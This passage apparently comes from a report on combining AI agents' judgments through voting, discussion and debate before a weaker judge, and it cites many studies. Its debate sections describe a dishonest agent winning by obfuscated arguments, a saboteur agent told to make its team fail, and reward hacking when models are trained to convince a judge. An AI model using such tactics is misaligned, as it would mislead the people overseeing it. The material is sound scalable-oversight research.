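The same records show how much the company could gain by combining answers. When every agent is wrong, selecting one of their answers can't give the right one. In Chen's study, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. Selecting among their answers could therefore have scored at most 94.8%, which is 11.2 points above the best model's 83.6%. A company can skip the vote if the possible gain is too small to justify the cost of running more agents.

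Reaching the ceiling would require knowing which agent to trust on each question. Chen tested four routers, programs that choose a model for each question, on another set of questions. They achieved almost none of the possible gain, and one chose the same model every time.

Average correlation can't replace a direct count of joint failures. Chen proves that groups of three or more can have the same accuracies and pairwise correlations but different rates of failing together. Suppose that in each of two groups, every agent is wrong on 20 of 100 questions and every pair is wrong together on 8. Both groups have a correlation of 0.25 and 2 effective votes, but their errors could fall like this:

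| | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 64 | 12 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| Second group | 56 | 36 | 0 | 8 | 92 |

The first group's vote is less accurate than any of its members, while the second group's is much more accurate. The number of effective votes can help reveal overlap between agents, but the company should also check how often the vote itself was right.

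### Discounting duplicates and separating sources

If two agents always give the same answer, they should share one vote. If their answers only partly overlap, a simple correction is to multiply each agent's log-odds weight by the group's effective votes divided by its number of agents. Three agents that are each 70% accurate, with a correlation of 0.4, have 1.67 effective votes, so each keeps 56% of its weight. When they agree, their combined weight is 1.41, a little above the exact figure of 1.27 in the dissenter example. More elaborate corrections can make results worse. One method that set the nine judges' weights from all their pairwise correlations improved the result on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on another test.

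Reducing the overlap in agents' errors is better than discounting for it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest giving models outside evidence through search or tools, training them on separate data, or training a checker on externally labelled examples. In the outage, one agent could read the release history, another could read the network logs, and a third could undo the update on a copy of the system to see whether the checkout recovers. That result doesn't depend on what any model learned in training. The agents should also record their diagnoses before reading one another's, because conversation can create new shared errors. If an AI judge makes the final decision, it should run on a different model from the agents, since judges tend to favour models like themselves.

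Separate sources are worth a small loss of accuracy, but not a large one. Suppose the company has three identical agents that are right 75% of the time. If it replaces two of them with independent agents that are right 65% of the time, a plain vote is right 76.4% of the time. If the replacements are right only 60% of the time, the vote is right 72% of the time, and the company would do better to let one of the original agents decide alone.

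## Letting the agents discuss before they decide

A vote counts the four agents' initial diagnoses. If the agents talk first, the network agent can post the log lines that show the link starting to fail, and the other three may change their answers before the vote. Discussion could then give the best-informed agent more influence without anyone having to set its weight. But those three may be swayed less by the log lines than by seeing that most agents already blame the update.

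### How a discussion works

Each agent first answers alone. In the next round, it receives the question again with its own previous answer and the other agents' answers and reasoning, then writes a new answer. The agents usually repeat this for two to five rounds, and a majority vote on their last answers decides the final answer. In the outage, three agents blame the update in the first round and one blames the cable. In the second round, each of those three reads two messages that support its answer and one about the failing link, while the network agent reads three messages that oppose its answer.

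Designers vary which agents see each other's messages. In a sparse discussion, each agent sees only some of the others' messages, which takes less computation. In a centralised discussion, a single agent reads everything and writes the group's new answer. The agents can also speak in turn instead of all at once, so the last speaker has read the most.

### Whether the best-informed agent prevails

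In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether discussion gives more influence to the best-informed agent. Each agent in a team of four answered privately, shared its answer, and then joined four rounds of discussion in random speaking order. The agents then gave their final answers separately, and the team's answer was the majority's choice.

Some of the tasks come from psychology experiments on human teams. In one, a crew has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by how much they would help it survive. In another, the team makes a similar ranking after a yacht fire, and in a third it ranks four candidates in a student election. The score adds up how many places each item is from its correct position, so lower is better. One agent received the facts behind the correct ranking, which made it the expert. In some runs, the other agents didn't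 know which one was the expert. In other runs, a message named the expert and told the team to start from the expert's full ranking and move an item only for a clear reason.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert hidden | Team, expert revealed | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student election | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

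Pappu and colleagues divide the team's shortfall into two parts. The first is the loss from failing to identify the expert, measured by how much the error drops when the message names the expert. The second is the loss from failing to use what the expert knew, measured by how far the remaining error exceeds the expert's own. On the Moon task, the first part is about zero and the second is about 10 points. They conclude that the main problem is failing to use expertise. This fits the two survival tasks well, but in the election, naming the expert closed nearly half of the gap.

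Judging from the transcripts, the teams seem to have gone wrong by compromising with the expert instead of deferring. In one Moon discussion, the expert explained that the spacesuits already control temperature, so the heating unit should stay low on the list. Another agent replied that both sides had a point and proposed moving the unit up to eighth place. On the Moon and election tasks, teams that compromised more fell further short of the expert, and teams that deferred more often, as Raz and Zagzebski recommend, came closer. On the third task, the pattern was too weak to rule out chance. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they didn't test this.

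Discussion did no harm when all four agents had the expert's information, as the last column of the table shows. On the Moon task, giving everyone the facts lowered the error to 16.2, while telling everyone whom to trust left it at 25.4. The comparison is imperfect because the four experts had the facts from the start instead of learning them from a colleague, but it still suggests that the network agent should send the others its logs as well as its conclusion.

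Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents. Larger teams did worse relative to the expert on all three tasks, even when they knew who the expert was. Each added member was a non-expert with a vote, so the expert had a smaller share of both the conversation and the decision.

The same dilution may protect a team from sabotage. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team fail, the team's results on the two survival tasks barely changed. But no agent in those teams had expert information, so the experiment doesn't show how a team with both an expert and a saboteur would fare.

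These ranking experiments used GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, and the results depend partly on the instructions. A program that improves prompts by trial and error found one that cut the team's error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, closing two-thirds of the gap to the expert's 13.6 in those runs. But that prompt told the agents to copy the expert exactly, which leaves little reason to hold a discussion.

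### Results with stronger models

Pappu and colleagues also gave 100 questions from each of five standard tests to teams of four different models, some of them much stronger, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each question, the researchers treated a model that had answered correctly as the expert, or the model with the best overall score if none had, so the expert could change from one question to the next.

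| Test | Vote, no discussion | Discussion, expert hidden | Discussion, expert revealed | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions in many fields) | 14.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
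| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 61.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The paper's main result is that teams fall short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. The "best member" here is an ideal that gets a question right whenever any model on the team does. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the team scored 28% and the ideal 47.5%, a relative shortfall of 41.1%. No real model achieves that ideal, and some of its score comes from lucky guesses. The team scored within two points of the best single model on four of the five tests. The exception was MATH-500, where the team included two models that were right less than 40% of the time.

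The paper also concludes that teams underperform by these amounts "even when told who the expert is", but that range comes from the runs in which the team wasn't told. When the team was told, the shortfall was between 3.7% and 24.2%, and the team beat the best single model on GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and narrowly on MATH-500. That comparison favors the team, because the researchers chose the expert for each question using the answer key, which a company wouldn't have during an outage. With only 100 questions per test, a five-point lead could also be due to chance.

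The first two columns are the most useful comparison for the company because neither method needs the answer key. Discussion beat a plain vote on all five tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, it raised the team's score from 14% to 28%, almost level with GPT-5, even though the other three models were right only about 14% of the time on average. On this test, at least, discussion gave more influence to the model that knew more, without anyone telling the agents which one it was.

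Earlier results with weaker models were less encouraging. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. When GPT-4o-mini discussed general-knowledge questions with two copies of Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, the group's score fell from 65.8% to 58.8%. When its partners were two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 65% to 68%. Stronger models may be better at recognising another agent's good argument, but the two studies also used different questions and procedures.

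### What makes an agent change its answer

An agent may change its answer in the second round simply because it gets a second try. To separate this effect from peer influence, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran every discussion twice, once as a control in which each agent went through the same number of rounds and saw its own previous answer but not the other agents' messages. Each group was three copies of one small model with 8 to 10 billion parameters, and the researchers compared three such models on 2,400 questions.

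The researchers first tested when an agent settles on its new answer. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, returned to the point where it had read the other agents' messages but written nothing, and made it answer immediately. With Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% in the control. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. In many cases, then, the explanation the agent went on to write had little to do with its choice. An operator who reads the transcript to find out why an agent changed its answer may learn less than they think.

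The reasoning that agents read did influence their answers. Qwen's odds of adopting a peer's answer rose by a factor of 1.8 when it saw only the answer, and by a factor of 3.7 when it saw only the reasoning, with the line that stated the answer removed. The same text also had more influence when the prompt presented it as the agent's own earlier opinion.

Batra and colleagues also described the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's answer by 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7 in the three models. Changing the peer from a member of the public to a professor multiplied them by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. All three models trusted a professor with a poor record less than a peer with no description at all. This pattern is more sensible than the one Ravikiran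 and Vohra found, in which a bare "subject expert" label led many models to drop correct answers. But a made-up record would have been just as persuasive, as it was with some models in their study.

With Qwen and Gemma, three rounds of discussion raised the group's accuracy by 1.2 points over the initial vote. With Llama the gain was 0.5 points, which could be chance. Discussion also raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer. Compared with the control, that share was higher by 3.1 points with Qwen, 3.6 with Gemma and 7.4 with Llama.

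Agreement therefore means less after a discussion than before it. When a group began split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the majority's original answer 73% to 83% of the time. On questions where the agents disagreed at first, a group of three had only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control. If the company's four agents all blame the update after a long discussion, the company should treat their agreement as little more than one opinion.

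These agents were copies of one model with the same information, so none could offer evidence the others lacked, as the network agent could with its logs. Larger models may also behave differently. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) studied discussions of political and social questions among newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. In more than 90% of comparisons, the agents ended with the option they had started with. Yet they reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. The questions had no correct answer, so the agents weren't wrong to keep their original choice. But an agent that says "I agree" in a transcript may not have changed its vote.

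### When some agents have false information

The agents in the outage might be honest and capable but have read something false, such as an out-of-date network diagram. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) created this situation by giving a false passage to one, two or all three agents in a group. They compared each discussion with a plain vote among three agents, with the same number misinformed. Without that comparison, a group with one misinformed member can look robust just because the other two outnumber it.

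When one agent was misinformed, discussion was never reliably better than the vote. On questions of moral judgment, it was worse with all three models tested, by 7 to 12 points, because the misinformed agent won over peers that would otherwise have outvoted it. The misinformed agent had more chances to convert its peers because it disagreed with them much more often. In any one disagreement, a peer was no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's.

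The results differed when most of the agents were misinformed. With two of the three models, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS, discussion beat the vote by up to 24 points. With Llama 3.3, it helped on some kinds of questions but did worse than the vote on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Discussion limited the damage but didn't undo it. When all three agents had read the false passage, the group still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't.

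The outage resembles the case where discussion helps, because three agents have read a release history that points to the wrong cause. Another result from the study is encouraging for the network agent. On WinoGrande, giving a true and relevant passage to one of three agents produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three. Giving a false passage to one agent produced only 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. True information therefore spread better than false information, although the difference was smaller on factual questions, and one model showed no difference on them.

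The company doesn't know in advance which case it is in. If it knew that three agents were misinformed, it could correct them. But it can control the speaking order. Peers adopted the misinformed agent's answer 24% to 62% of the time when it spoke last, but at most 17% of the time when it spoke first. The danger is greatest if the group takes the last speaker's answer as its consensus, because a misinformed agent who speaks last then decides the result alone.

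Becker and colleagues also found that it helps to add one sentence to the prompt warning that the extra information may be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting. It made no measurable difference when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote didn't help, perhaps because the others had already stated their answers. Two AI judges had confirmed that the false passages were misleading, so ordinary errors would probably do less harm.

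### Why discussion may not raise accuracy

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion. In their model, each agent has a probability for each answer and treats every answer it hears as one more piece of evidence. Suppose an agent gives the right cause a probability p, and holds that view as firmly as if it had already heard m answers. It now hears n answers, which may include its own, and on average each is right with probability q. Its expected probability for the right cause becomes

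(m × p + n × q) / (m + n)

If the agents are equally good, q equals p and the expression equals p. For example, an agent might start with a probability of 70% and a firmness of 10, then hear three answers from equally good agents. Its expected new probability is (7 + 2.1)/13, which is still 70%. The probability rises to 77% if all three answers are right and falls to 54% if all three are wrong, but the possible changes average out to zero. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

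The model also shows what happens when one agent knows more. Suppose the network agent's probability for the right cause is 90%, the other three are at 60%, and all four have a firmness of 10. The average is 67.5%. After one round in which everyone hears all four answers, the network agent's expected probability drops to 83.6% and the others' rises to 62.1%. The average stays at 67.5% because the three together gain only as much as the network agent loses. This resembles the compromising that Pappu and colleagues saw in their transcripts.

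Discussion can make a group less accurate even if its members' average accuracy stays the same. Three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time are right 78.4% of the time under a majority vote. If they first talk until they all adopt the answer of one randomly chosen member, each agent is still right 70% of the time, but the group's accuracy falls to 70% because the vote no longer has independent errors to cancel out.

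Choi and colleagues found much the same in experiments with five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Across seven tests, a vote without discussion was right 76.9% of the time on average. That fell to 73.8% after two rounds of discussion and 70.5% after five. The centralised version did worst, at 65.5% after two rounds. The researchers then had agents adopt the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time, which raised the two-round average to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

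The theorem applies only to agents that count one another's answers and ignore the reasons. In this model, the network agent's forty log lines would have the same effect as the single word "cable". The proof is therefore a good argument against having agents exchange bare verdicts, but a much weaker one against having them exchange evidence. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) analyse a different model, in which discussion can beat a vote because one response that fits the truth especially well can pull the others towards it.

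Another way around the theorem is to change which agents listen to which. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) appoints one agent as leader and has it answer alone. If the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer suggest that it is sure, the process stops. Otherwise, a supporter agent criticises the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, it consults another supporter and then, if necessary, an expert agent. The theorem no longer applies because only the leader updates, and its probability need not match the average of the agents it hears.

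Escaping the theorem doesn't prove that accuracy will rise. For that, Yoa and colleagues assume that when the leader is unsure, a supporter has a correct answer often enough, that seeing it makes the leader more likely to be right, and that consulting supporters does no harm otherwise. The gain is then at least

share of questions on which the leader is unsure × chance that a supporter has a correct answer × improvement from seeing it

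If these are 20%, 50% and 30 points, the gain is at least 3 points. This result depends mostly on the assumptions. The first would fail if the supporters shared the leader's blind spots, because they would then rarely have a correct answer when the leader lacked one.

In tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500, the leader system scored 87.2%, compared with 86.4% for a vote among seven answers and 74.8% for an ordinary discussion. It used about 1,100 tokens per question, against 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for the discussion, so its main advantage over a vote is that it uses far fewer tokens. However, the system depends on choosing a good leader beforehand. If one of the three agents that blame the update led the group and was confident, it would never consult the network agent.

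Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep the discussion equal but have agents give more weight to confident answers. They prove that the agents' expected accuracy then rises, as long as confident answers are more often right. Since stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in most models, they trained theirs on questions with known answers to report confidence accurately and to use other agents' confidence. They also had the model write ten first answers and started the discussion from the five that differed most. With Qwen2.5-7B, the two changes together beat a plain vote by 0.5 to 7.1 points, depending on the test.

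### Answering first, then sharing evidence

The company can get much of the benefit of discussion and still keep the votes independent. Each of the four agents should record its diagnosis and confidence before it sees the others'. These first answers show how much the agents disagree. Track records should be based on them, because otherwise an agent would earn credit for copying an accurate agent's final answer. The first answers also preserve the network agent's dissent in case the others later persuade it to abandon its cable diagnosis.

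The agents should then share what they have read, but not yet say which cause they favour. In the experiments by Batra and colleagues, answers given without reasons still swayed Qwen, so a message that three agents blame the update could influence the fourth without giving it any information about the fault. The network agent posts its forty log lines with their times, and another posts the release history. The prompt should warn the agents that any of this may be wrong. If the evidence is too long or too sensitive to share, the agents have little to discuss, and a weighted vote on their first answers is probably better.

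After reading the shared evidence, each agent answers again on its own, and the company applies its weights to these second answers. One exchange will often be enough, since further rounds add cost and tend to increase agreement faster than accuracy. Agreement is also a poor reason to stop and act. Wang, Xie and colleagues warn in *From Debate to Decision* that a system that stops as soon as its agents agree can confidently commit to a wrong answer.

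The company should compare the two sets of answers before it acts. If the three agents switch to blaming the cable after reading that the link began to fail at 1:55, five minutes before the update, they have a reason that a technician can check. If the network agent switches to blaming the update although nobody has posted an explanation for the failing link, the company should still consider the agent's first answer and send someone to look at the cable.

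## Having stronger agents argue before a weaker judge

In a vote or a discussion, the agents that propose answers also choose between them. Debate instead leaves the choice to a judge, which may know less than either agent. The company can then use what the network agent knows without letting it decide. This works only if following an argument is easier than finding the fault, and if the agent with the right answer usually has the better argument.

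### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks as the winner the agent that gave the most true and useful information. An agent that plays this game many times against a copy of itself should learn to give answers it can defend. It can then answer new questions without a debate, so the judge's verdicts are mainly a training signal. A company could also hold a single debate to settle one question, such as what broke the checkout.

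Both uses depend on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting, and they illustrate it with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each agent picks the objection it thinks the other can't answer, so the judge can decide after a short exchange, without comparing every destination or hearing every possible argument.

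A judge can even catch errors in work it could never do itself. Suppose an agent claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The agent must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. Its opponent points to a half with a wrong count, the agent splits that half again, and after about ten splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For a range of a billion, about 30 splits would be enough.

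Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to compare debate with checking a single agent's answer. A judge that checks one agent's answer can settle questions whose answers come with a short proof, a class known as NP. With perfect play, debate extends this to PSPACE, which covers any question a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript. These results assume agents with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes a mistake, so debate may achieve less in practice.

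In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues used a program that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. Two agents that could see the whole image, one honest and one dishonest, then argued for different digits by revealing three pixels each. The program picked the right digit 88.9% of the time when both agents had to name their digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time when the dishonest agent could change its answer during the debate. The agents couldn't lie about the pixels, and Irving and colleagues think debate works only if the evidence that agents reveal can't be false. In the outage, the judge should therefore get log lines straight from the logging system, not from an agent that has retyped them.

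Irving and colleagues worried mainly about the judge. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a true argument may rest on a premise that both agents accept but the judge doesn't. Their suggested remedies include taking a majority vote of several judges and giving more weight to people who judge better. The question of how much authority the better-informed should have then arises for judges too.

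### When neither agent can find the flaw

An honest agent may lose a debate even when it knows its opponent is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated-arguments problem. For example, two agents might debate whether a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest agent says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both agents know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. The honest agent has to challenge one and will probably pick a range with no factor in it, so the dishonest agent wins.

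An agent that blames the update could do the same thing by splitting its case into two hundred claims about how the new code behaves. The network agent may be sure from the timing that the case is wrong, but it would still have to find the false claim. The agent that blames the update needn't know which claim is false either.

One solution is to make agents write out their whole argument in a form that a person can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses this approach and proves that the honest side can then win with limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to documentation so thorough that it answers every plausible criticism of a program in advance. This requirement gives up much of the benefit of debate, which was that the judge could look at only one small part of the argument.

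One proposed solution gives the two agents different jobs. The prover breaks its answer into smaller claims. The estimator states how likely each claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach one that the human judge can check. The prover gains or loses in proportion to the estimator's error, depending on whether the prover named the right direction.

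Suppose the prover splits a false answer into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither agent can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 90%. If the prover says that one of these probabilities is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points because the claim is true and a 10% chance of losing 90 points because the claim is false. On average it gains nothing, so it can't benefit from a flaw that neither agent can find. An honest prover that knows its claims are true does much better. If the estimator gives one of them only 50%, the prover can take that claim all the way to the human judge and gain 50 points.

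The drawback is that the estimator can defeat a correct argument by doubting every part of it a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true has a ρ of 10, so if the estimator gives each claim a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have up to a 50% chance of being wrong. In their example of a more stable argument, two-thirds of studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4, and a 5% chance of error in each study gives the conclusion at most a 20% chance of being wrong.

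The network agent would therefore do better to cite several separate signs of a failing link than to build one long chain of reasoning. If its argument is correct but unstable, the procedure will reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protection against false arguments doesn't depend on stability.

The proof also guarantees only that the estimator wins on average over many questions, so it could still lose in a particular outage. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists this among the method's weaknesses, along with a weaker notion of equilibrium than earlier work used. The guaranteed reward for an honest prover is as small as 1/ρ to the power of d + 1, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096 of the largest reward available in the last round, which would be a very weak training signal. An earlier version of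 the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found the error and fixed it.

### Early experiments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued about a question on it before judges who couldn't see the story. With no help, AI judges chose the right one of two answers 48% of the time and human judges 60%. Consultancy, in which one agent argued for one answer, raised these figures to 54% and 78%. Debate, in which two agents argued for opposing answers, raised them to 76% and 88%. Software marked every quotation that really came from the story, so the judges had some evidence they could trust.

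Khan and colleagues also made the agents more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to win and found that judges became 4 points more accurate in debates, with no such improvement in consultancy.

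Consultancy was a weak baseline in these comparisons because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real adviser would usually argue for the answer it believed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier tests with people, many of the judges' mistakes came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

The judges in these experiments also lacked the text, so debate may have helped mainly by showing them the right passages. The network agent could do that by posting its forty log lines. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate had a smaller lead over consultancy when Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weak judges in 2024 on maths, coding and logic problems that the judges could read for themselves.

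### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A proposer solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, a copy of the same model, read the solution and said whether it agreed. Neither had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only the proposer. The problems came from a set of 976 programming tasks and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

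They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A useless judge can still have high plain accuracy. If the proposer is right 74% of the time, a judge that accepts every solution is also right 74% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 42.5%. The last two columns of the table show how often judges that reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

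| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

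Debate produced large gains for three pairs and no measurable gain for the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, because the judge then did better in consultancy. Most of the benefit came from rejecting bad solutions. Judges in the three successful pairs accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often, typically because the critic gave them something specific to test, such as an input that made the program fail.

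Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at telling right from wrong, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Their judges also did less checking once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it. Since both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the study can't show which matters more, and five pairs is a small sample.

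*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post about the same work, describes the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge. This can't simply mean the ability to solve the problems, because Gemini 3 Flash solves only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and still benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solves 59% of the programming tasks and didn't.

Judges in the three successful pairs were just as accurate without the rebuttals. When they saw only the opening statements, they gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap, so the benefit there came from independent criticism rather than extra text. A company could therefore ask for one answer and one critique, which costs less than a full debate.

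In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own. The company could have got almost the same result by following the critic directly. A judge is still worth having if the critic might be misleading, but these critics chose their own side and had nothing to gain by deceiving. The experiment is good evidence that a second opinion from a strong model helps, but much weaker evidence that a judge can control a strong model that argues to win.

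### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, and each judge chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. For example, a judge might believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, then read a debate about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s.

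| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then took a plain vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then took a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Reading debates raised people's accuracy by 16 points, while questioning a consultant didn't improve it. But the 16-point rise overstates debate's advantage, because the debate readers started about 10 points below the consultancy group. They finished 9 points ahead. Their final accuracy of 57.6% was also modest, since guessing would be right half the time and they had just read the best arguments a strong model could give them.

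The weighted vote did best, though by only 2.8 points over the plain vote. Weighting by confidence makes sense here because the judges were right more often when they were more confident. Among judges who read debates, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Talking to one another after the debate didn't help the human judges, whose accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. As with the agents in a discussion, it seems better to collect the judges' verdicts separately.

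Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had less room to improve than people did, since most of them already answered most of the questions correctly. Weighted voting did not clearly help AI judges.

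Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels and planted true or false beliefs in their prompts. On panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a true view 16.5% of the time and a false view 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models the pattern reversed, and judges in the minority gave up a true view 11.1% of the time and a false view 27.8% of the time. This is another reason to choose judges from different developers, although models told what to believe may not behave like models that make their own mistakes.

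People may also do no better than if they had accepted the strong model's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 192 people hard questions on subjects like surgery and contract law, with an older OpenAI model to help them. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who talked to it and 73% for those who also read its arguments for both answers. In the main experiment, 106 people researched another model's answers online and became more confident in them even when they were wrong. The study tested only single arguments for each side, so a full debate might do better. Accepting the model's answer is still the right baseline, because a company that already has a strong agent can always do that.

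### Training agents to win debates

Most of these studies used models not trained to win debates. Such training rewards a model for whatever convinces the judge, so it can learn tactics unrelated to the truth. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it also fits this subject's definition of manipulation.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents reward hacking. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the basic version, the judge read each solution, and the judge's verdict became the reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. A third version rewarded correct answers directly. In the other two, the researchers used the true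 answers only to measure the results.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

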